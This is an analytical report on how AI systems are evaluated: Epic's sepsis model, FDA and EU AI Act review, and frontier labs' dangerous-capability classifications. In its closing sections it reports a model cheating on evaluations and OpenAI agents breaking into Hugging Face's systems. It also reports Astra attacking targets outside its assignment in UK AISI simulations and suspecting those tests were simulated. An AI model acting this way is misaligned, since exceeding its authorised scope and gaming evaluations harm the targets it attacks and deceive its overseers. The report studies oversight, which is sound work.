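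Michigan Medicine sent an alert when the score reached 6. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18% of the total). It identified 843 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709 (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. All but 183 of the 843 patients with sepsis it identified had received timely antibiotics.

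Epic interpreted the same number more favourably, saying in the statement Jercich quotes that its model would likely have identified 183 patients who otherwise might have been missed. It also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. This objection has some merit on alert burden, although a threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range and the hospital's own committee had chosen it. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the choice of threshold cannot explain the gap in AUC because AUC does not depend on it.

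Epic's better objection, reported in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, was that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients. Simply rescaling the scores would have kept patients in the same order, so the AUC would not have changed, but refitting the model to Michigan's data might have raised it.

Epic (2021) also cited an independent study in which its warning system led to faster antibiotic treatment and better patient outcomes. A hospital can benefit from a mediocre predictor if staff respond well to its alerts, so the claim that the system helps patients and the claim that its scores are accurate need separate evidence.

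### Why the results diverged

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic developed its model using cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh thought billing codes were an imprecise guide to who has sepsis, though he did not accuse Epic of a calculation error. He pointed out that a model trained on the cases clinicians recognised would learn little about the ones they miss.

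Timing mattered even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, recalculated the model's performance on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations after removing progressively more of the late scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
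| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise when a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered them. The model would then seem to predict something the doctor already knew. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff ordered treatment or diagnostic tests before the patient met the formal criteria. Some of the fall in AUC may come from having less data early in a hospital stay, which Kamran and colleagues examined separately. Even so, a model that does no better than chance before staff act cannot give them much warning.

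In a comparison of nine hospitals, the Epic sepsis model performed worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). In two county emergency departments, it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

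The local sepsis rate affects the alert burden even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. If π is the share of patients with sepsis, the share of flagged patients who have it is

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

PPV stands for positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases the model flags (33% at Michigan), and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis it does not flag (83%). With Michigan's sepsis rate of about 7%, the formula gives a PPV of 12%. In a hospital with a rate of 2%, it would give about 4%, and staff would have to check about 26 flagged patients to find one case.

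A careful reader could have found several of these weaknesses in documents. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that its customers could see the model's formula, inputs, accuracy measurements and training information. A hospital's data scientist could have worked out from the outcome definition and the list of inputs that the model might be detecting doctors' suspicions, and could have questioned the billing codes. But to find out how much either problem mattered, a reviewer needed timed scores and treatment orders for individual patients, which could have come from Epic's original data. A reviewer needed Michigan's own records to find out how its mix of patients affected the results and how many alerts its staff would face.

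The documents were also available only to customers, so before 2021 this reading would have been a second-party review. Many hospitals lacked the staff to do one. An editorial published with the Michigan study argued that health systems should support data scientists who can evaluate such models, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

### The second version

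Epic began developing a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The new model combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

Outside results for this version are close to Epic's own. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems on 227,091 patient encounters. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's validation. The original model ran in the background at the same sites and had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84.

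The new model still raised many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Catching 60% of cases took a threshold score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The model also cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this affected 30% of sepsis cases, which the researchers excluded from the performance figures.

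The choice of patients can also raise an AUC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model at the Mass General Brigham health system in the United States without showing its scores to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. About two-thirds of these encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and it is easier to distinguish a septic patient from someone with a minor injury than from another very sick person. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

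Dutta and colleagues also repeated the timing test. Under Sepsis-3, performance did not fall when they kept only scores from before an order for antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. The newer model may therefore still depend partly on what clinicians have noticed, though much less than the old one. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

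### Evidence for authorised devices

An FDA review would not necessarily have produced evidence of this kind. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 AI devices, and only 53% of them had FDA summaries that described any part of a study's design. Six summaries reported a randomised trial, and 31 gave the patients' demographic characteristics. The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that stated one. The FDA's reviewers may have seen data that the summaries left out, but a hospital relying on the summaries to decide whether to buy a device could not examine that data.

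Published evidence is even scarcer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* searched trial registries and journals for every AI device the FDA had allowed on the market by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and 12 to peer-reviewed publications. Only three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The search could have missed studies that do not name the commercial product, and a program that measures a heart chamber on a scan may not need a mortality trial. Still, the totals are so low that buyers should not assume that an FDA-cleared device has a published outside validation.

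### Updates after clearance

A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again if it changes an authorised device in a way that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Reapplying would be slow for AI software that its maker retrains every few months. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

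The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and the protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and the performance the new version must reach. It also includes an impact assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without another application, as long as it keeps records of the tests. A significant change outside the plan still requires a new submission.

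The FDA therefore reviews the test before the results exist, which stops the manufacturer from choosing an easier test after a disappointing result. But the manufacturer still runs the test and decides whether the update passes, normally without showing the FDA the results before release. The quality of the review depends on how precisely the plan defines success.

Such a plan might let each hospital retrain the second version of Epic's model, provided the retrained model reached an AUC of 0.80 on recent local patients whose data were not used in training. The plan would need to define sepsis and exclude scores from after treatment began. Otherwise, the update could pass for the same reasons that the first version looked good. Epic's move from the first version to the second changed both the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and would probably have needed a new submission.

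A model's performance can also change when its software does not. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek describes a jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled elective surgery. A plan that requires new tests only after a software update would not have required any then. To catch such a change, the plan would also have to require monitoring of the model in use and set a limit on alerts or errors beyond which the manufacturer must test again.

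## European certification of high-risk systems and evaluation of general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has two schemes for checking AI. One certifies "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, much as the EU certifies lifts and medical devices. The other applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must evaluate them for large-scale dangers. In both schemes the developer does most of the checking, and the rules determine when someone from outside must take part.

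### Who examines a high-risk system

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them. The products include medical devices and toys. AI in these products is high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment under the law that covers it.

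The company that puts a system on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must show that the system meets requirements on data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters. Article 43 determines who examines the evidence:

| System | Procedure | Outside review before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | Internal control | None |
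| Biometric system, harmonised standards applied in full | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | Optional |
| Biometric system, standards missing, restricted or only partly applied | Notified body | Compulsory |
| AI in a regulated product | The product's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Depends on the product law |

Biometric systems here are those that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features or infer their emotions.

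Internal control is first-party review. The provider compares its quality management, technical documentation and development process with the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration of conformity. The reviewer may have helped build the system. IEC 61508 is stricter because it requires review by at least an uninvolved colleague, even when the worst outcome is a minor injury.

A notified body can examine a system much more deeply. Annex VII of the Act gives it the technical documentation and access to the training and testing data. During the same review, it can ask for further evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also obtain the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting other reasonable means.

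Providers normally choose and pay the notified body, so they could look for a lenient one, as bond sellers did with rating agencies. Article 43 prevents this for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use: a public regulator replaces the notified body in any third-party assessment.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and partly addressed the problem for another group of systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If one of these systems needs third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and entrusts the work to a notified body. The provider still pays, but the notified body acts on behalf of the Commission, which can withdraw the work if the body does it badly. The arrangement leaves out regulated products, so it will matter mostly for biometric systems.

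### AI inside regulated products

AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual conformity assessment, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. A sepsis predictor sold in Europe as a medical device would probably need assessment by a notified body, whereas American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis predictor without FDA review.

Some product laws, such as toy safety law, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The maker of a toy that contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, covering all the AI requirements. In the Omnibus, the European Union clarified that adding an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body.

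The Omnibus also narrowed the group of high-risk products. AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component. The provider determines the system's intended purpose, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider intended. Without this condition, a provider could avoid assessment by understating its system's purpose, much as Boeing's rating of MCAS reduced the scrutiny of that function. The provider is still the first to judge whether a failure would be dangerous, and a regulator might not examine that judgement until something has gone wrong.

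This part of the scheme no longer covers machinery. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Standards in place of a reviewer

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then lists in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not.

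The presumption of conformity makes self-assessment easier to defend for most Annex III systems, and it can remove the need for an outside reviewer for biometric systems. A provider of face-recognition software may certify itself if it applies all of the relevant standard, but needs a notified body if it applies only part of it.

This does follow uncertainty to some extent. Once experts have agreed on how to measure a system's rate of false face matches, a provider has less room to invent an easy test. But the provider might still apply the agreed test badly or use unrepresentative photographs, and the existence of a standard does not show whether this has happened. Nor does a standard reduce the harm to someone whom police arrest because of a false match.

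In the Omnibus, the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, citing the late arrival of standards and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks. Obligations for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, every provider of a new biometric system will need assessment by a notified body, which is more outside review than legislators planned.

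That would require enough competent notified bodies. The Omnibus lets a body that already certifies products assess the AI in them if its existing approval covered certain independence and competence requirements. Such bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules start. An applicant must specify which systems it can assess, using a list of codes for uses and technologies. A body wanting to certify emotion recognition in video would apply under one code for emotion recognition and another for image and video processing. AI agents fall under a general code for emerging technologies not covered by the other codes.

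### Modified systems and older ones

A certified system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance do not count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that the FDA authorises those plans. Under internal control, the provider writes and approves the plan, and later decides whether a change falls within it.

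A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. A recruitment agency that adapts a general chatbot to rank applicants would therefore have to certify the adapted system. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's developer must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the agency access for testing. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency can still rely on a separate rule that requires suppliers to agree in writing on the information the agency needs, but a small agency has little bargaining power with a large developer.

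Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus, a single unit sold before those dates covers later units of the same type and model, which gives providers a reason to sell one early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Until then, a police force could lawfully use an older system that nobody has assessed under the Act.

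### Should hiring, credit and policing systems certify themselves?

The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment on the grounds that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, while the risks of a system such as a hiring tool are of a different kind. The EU therefore chose to limit third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". An inspector can overload a lift to see whether the brake holds, but there is no equally settled test for whether a program treats job applicants fairly. Fairness may also depend on which jobs the employer advertises and whether its managers follow the program's ranking, and a certifier that examined the program once before sale would see little of this.

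Certification also costs money, and many providers are small companies. A shortage of certifiers could keep useful products off the market without making anyone safer. Public authorities can still do some checking afterwards. Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, and since the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through those authorities.

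But these later checks depend on someone suspecting a problem. A rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot compare it with thousands of others. The provider may not discover the error either, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have worked, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Police data have a related defect, since they record where officers looked for crime as well as where it happened. Bank validators compare predictions with outcomes, but this method works poorly when the system's own decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

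The provider also chooses what to measure. Suppose that a lender's model refuses applicants whom it expects to default. Let p be the share of a group who would default, PPV the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and s the share of future defaulters whom the model refuses. The share of reliable applicants whom it wrongly refuses is

FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × s

A credit model can have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity in two groups of applicants. For example, in each group, 50% of the applicants it refuses would have defaulted, and it refuses 60% of those who would default. By these measures, it is equally accurate for both groups. But if 10% of one group and 20% of the other would default, the model wrongly refuses about 7% of the reliable applicants in the first group and 15% in the second. The provider could truthfully report either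 comparison. When default rates differ, no imperfect model can equalise PPV, sensitivity and the rate of wrongful refusals across both groups, so someone has to decide which inequality is acceptable. Under internal control, the provider makes that decision and then assesses whether it was reasonable.

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, and the provider decides this itself. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, although the Omnibus reduced the information it has to register.

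The argument from capacity is sound for now, but the supply of reviewers can grow, and a shortage of them doesn't make the systems less dangerous. Compulsory outside review is easiest to justify for policing, where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty, and for hiring or credit tools that many employers or lenders share, because one error then affects applicants everywhere they apply. Reanalyzing the provider's results by group would catch the problem in the lending example and cost much less than a full certification. To protect banks, American and British supervisors already expect an independent person to challenge important lending models, but Article 43 gives applicants no equivalent protection.

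The Commission can extend third-party assessment to these uses without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Evidence on how well internal control works will be hard to collect unless regulators re-examine a sample of self-assessed systems, including some that have prompted no complaint.

### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

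A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of tasks, and developers build chatbots, coding agents and other systems on it. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks of large-scale harm that are specific to the most advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

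Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The article does not expressly require outside evaluators, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part and a statement by the experts who led its drafting. They assumed that only five to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk duties, and warned that the compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

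The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The European Union confirmed in the Omnibus that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, though developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Under Appendix 3.5 of the chapter, developers must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk the developers have identified, in addition to running their own tests. These risks always include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tests are part of a full risk assessment that the developer must complete before placing the model on the market.

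Evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and secure handling of information, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. A biologist who has never evaluated a model would not qualify alone. The chapter defines evaluators as independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and if the developer does not control their conclusions. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to classify under this definition because OpenAI could legally block some of METR's conclusions. The definition also does not require independent methods, so an evaluator could meet it while using the developer's own test tasks.

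Under the chapter's access requirements, evaluators should receive, as appropriate, the model's written reasoning, its raw internal outputs and a version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model can do. They should also receive relevant training data, past test results and enough computing power to repeat runs. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, much longer than METR's minimum for a time-horizon evaluation. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which stops it from learning their questions and training later models to answer them.

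Developers report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Their Model Report must contain all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen records of what the model did in each evaluation. Five records give only a weak check. If the model cheats in a share q of its runs, the chance that at least one of five random records shows it is

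1 − (1 − q)⁵

If a model cheats in 5% of runs, a reviewer who reads five randomly chosen records has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one case, and would need 59 records for a 95% chance. The AI Office can request a larger sample, which would let it re-analyse the evidence properly. But the developer may release the model once it has submitted the report, without waiting for the AI Office's verdict. The AI Office can also let the developer submit an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

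The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, stated the duty more simply. Developers were to ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment, and the AI Office was among the possible testers. The final version is more useful to an evaluator because a developer could have interpreted the draft's "sufficient" testing as a few days with a restricted model. It also defines more exactly when a developer can do without an independent evaluator.

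### The exemption for similar models

A developer does not need external evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin, on short benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur and know of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

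This exemption has a reasonable basis, because another month of testing may reveal little about a smaller, weaker version of a model that evaluators have already studied. The developer must explain the comparison between the two models in its Model Report and leave a wider safety margin when measurements are uncertain.

The difficulty is the choice of reference model. A model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify if the developer understands it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model qualifies if the full risk assessment found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its report. The chapter does not seem to require outside evaluators to have tested either kind, so a model exempt from external evaluation could become the reference for the next one, just as a 510(k) device can rely on an older device that never had a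 clinical trial. The developer may also disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk, though ten successive gains of 2% on a benchmark would compound to about 22%.

Benchmark scores also depend on decisions that an outsider might question, such as how METR chose to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that counted cheating as failure might conclude that a model was no more capable than its predecessor. A known increase in cheating should then disqualify the model under the last condition, but a developer that had not examined the logs would not know about the increase. The condition would work better if it required the developer to look for differences in specified ways.

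The exemption does not depend on how severe the harm could be. A developer applies the same test to manipulation and to biological weapons, although a mistake about biological weapons could kill far more people and might be impossible to reverse.

### The exemption when nobody qualified is available

A developer can also go ahead without external evaluators if it has searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The chapter gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

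A practical reason for the exemption is that few organisations can test a frontier model for every systemic risk. Without it, one fully booked evaluator could delay a release for months. Evaluators would also have considerable power over developers that had done nothing wrong.

But a shortage of evaluators has nothing to do with how dangerous the model is, and it is most likely where the uncertainty is greatest, because few people are experts in a new kind of risk. Under IEC 61508, novelty is a reason to choose a more independent assessor, while here it can lead to having no independent assessor. The developer also influences whether the search for an evaluator succeeds, since evaluators may decline over the confidentiality terms, timetable or access it offers.

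Requiring developers to consider the added uncertainty only partly solves the problem. A cautious developer might release the model to fewer customers or strengthen its safeguards until it finds an evaluator, but another might note the uncertainty, widen its safety margin slightly and proceed as planned. The chapter would follow risk more closely if, for the gravest dangers, failure to find an evaluator led to a limited release or a request for the AI Office to test the model.

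After release, developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Similar models are exempt from this duty too, but a developer that could not find evaluators before release must still provide the access. Developers cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators may find a problem that nobody looked for before release, but people will already be using the model by then.

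### Reviewing the developer's assessment and its security

An external evaluator produces new evidence about a model. Someone also has to examine what the developer concluded from all the evidence, including its list of threats and its decision that the risk was acceptable. METR did this kind of review for Anthropic's risk report.

The Code's requirements for this review are much weaker than its requirements for testing. It requires internal assurance that the company's risk management is adequate, and external assurance only "as appropriate". A developer could commission excellent outside tests and then release the model without anyone independent examining how it interpreted the results. Illinois and California address this kind of oversight in audit laws. In Europe, the AI Office can review the developer's interpretation when it reads the Model Report, which must include a detailed justification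 of the decision to proceed and any available reports from external evaluators.

Security is a separate matter because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, however well the developer tested them. Developers must arrange independent external security reviews if their internal expertise is inadequate. Their own staff judge whether it is, and a weak security team may be the least able to recognise its weakness. The chapter does require other checks, including frequent simulated attacks. A developer is exempt from the security commitment if its model is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download. This exemption does reflect the consequences of a theft, since stealing the weaker model would give an attacker little.

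### The Commission's own evaluations

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

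The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*). The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). Such an evaluation could be deeper than one a developer commissions. The developer does not choose the evaluator, and it cannot avoid the evaluation by arguing that its model resembles an older one or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

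The Commission's power to evaluate models under Article 92 is discretionary, and a release does not have to wait for the Commission to use it. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating the social network X over its Grok chatbot under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the investigation followed the appearance of manipulated sexual images on the platform. That case concerned harm that had already occurred, whereas an Article 92 evaluation could look for a dangerous ability before anyone had misused it.

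How often the Commission can do this will depend on its staff. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and higher pay for technical specialists. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. The office can draw on outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

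The AI Office has limited staff, so it will have to choose which models to test. Signatories that used no external evaluator must explain why in their Model Reports, so the office could begin with models whose developers looked for an evaluator but couldn't find one.

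## Dangerous-capability classifications at OpenAI and Anthropic

A frontier developer usually classifies how dangerous a model is before any regulator examines it. In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest rating on its scale for dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had passed its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not its upper one. Outsiders did some of the testing on both models, but each company wrote its own thresholds and decided what the results meant, much as Boeing rated the hazard of its own MCAS software.

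### How a classification works

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, says they were originally meant to push companies to build protections before they were needed. A company would declare in advance that training a model with a given ability was unsafe without certain protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, and tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do so during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

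No test directly measures whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, so the company chooses proxy tests and sets an indicative score for each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a biology test of 60 multiple-choice questions on which Astra scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. But Astra had declined to answer many questions fully, and when OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the threshold. This is the cautious way to count them, because a user who got past the refusals might obtain the answers.

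Company staff then weigh the results together. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and senior leadership decides. Before its 2026 revision, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) left the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These are first-party decisions, made by people whose company wants to release the model.

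### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

On 7 August, OpenAI stated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many real-world critical systems that are hardened, meaning they have extra protections against attack. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

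Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected this score was inflated, because the model had probably encountered some of the flaws in training. It therefore built a private test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence closest to the threshold's wording came from OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, told it to find a way in, and supervised it without suggesting ideas. Astra broke into both. According to the system card, it first broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. The announcement two days earlier had omitted this. Astra adapted its attack to the official version in 12 hours, so OpenAI's conclusion still held, but a reviewer with only the announcement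 would not have known to ask about the missing protections.

OpenAI withheld the names of the products because some users might not yet have installed fixes. That is a good reason, but without the names, outsiders cannot check how well protected the targets were. They also cannot easily judge whether success against a browser and an operating system shows that Astra could defeat "many" hardened systems.

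Irregular, an AI security company, tested Astra separately. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding, though seven is a small sample. If a model had a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge independently, the chance that it would fail all seven would be

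(2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06

The two groups may also have used "hardened" differently. The public evidence of success against hardened targets comes from OpenAI's in-house tests.

Outside evidence was uneven across the rest of OpenAI's case:

| OpenAI's claim about Astra | OpenAI's own evidence | Outside evidence in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| It can attack well-protected systems | Benchmarks and supervised tests on a browser and an operating system | Irregular found large gains, but no success on fully hardened targets |
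| Its safeguards resist misuse | Automated attacks and in-house testers | Four private organisations found no bypass that met the severity criteria |
| It respects limits on its authority | No violations in several tests | The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) observed violations in simulation |
| It is below Critical in biology | Four tests below their indicative scores | SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested related abilities |
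| It is below High in AI self-improvement | Five tests | None in that part of the card |

OpenAI published the outside results in its own system card, mostly as summaries a few paragraphs long. Readers would have to request Irregular's raw data.

After OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. It encrypted stored copies of the model and monitored its use inside the company, alerting staff who could stop it. It had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI then reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for approved users. Its leadership judged these measures sufficient, based partly on an internal report that OpenAI did not publish in full.

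That second decision allowed the release, so it deserved at least as much scrutiny as the classification. It relied partly on the claim that Astra would respect limits. In a test OpenAI designed, a model given a very hard task could instead break into a nearby system it had no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. In a different test of similar behaviour, designed by UK AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500.

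Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated, so these rates may not predict what it would do on a real network. Still, the new test showed that Astra's restraint depended heavily on how explicit the limits were, which a repeat of OpenAI's test would probably have missed.

### Claude Opus 5.5 below CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. *CB Threat Models*, by hugobowne, gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. A model reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

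Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as past CB-1 but not CB-2. It gives two main reasons. The model performed only modestly differently from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The finding therefore depends on an earlier one about another model, which Anthropic itself had described as uncertain. Later findings depend on Opus 5.5 in turn:

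| Model | Anthropic's confidence that it is below CB-2 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | "A much less clear judgment" than for earlier models | Tests of the model |
| Mythos 5.1 | Held "with some uncertainty" | Human-run and automated tests |
| Opus 5.5 | No such qualification in the executive summary | Tests and comparison with Mythos 5.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Same conclusion as for Opus 5.5 | Less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests |
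| Haiku 5.5 | Same conclusion as for stronger models | Automated tests and comparison |

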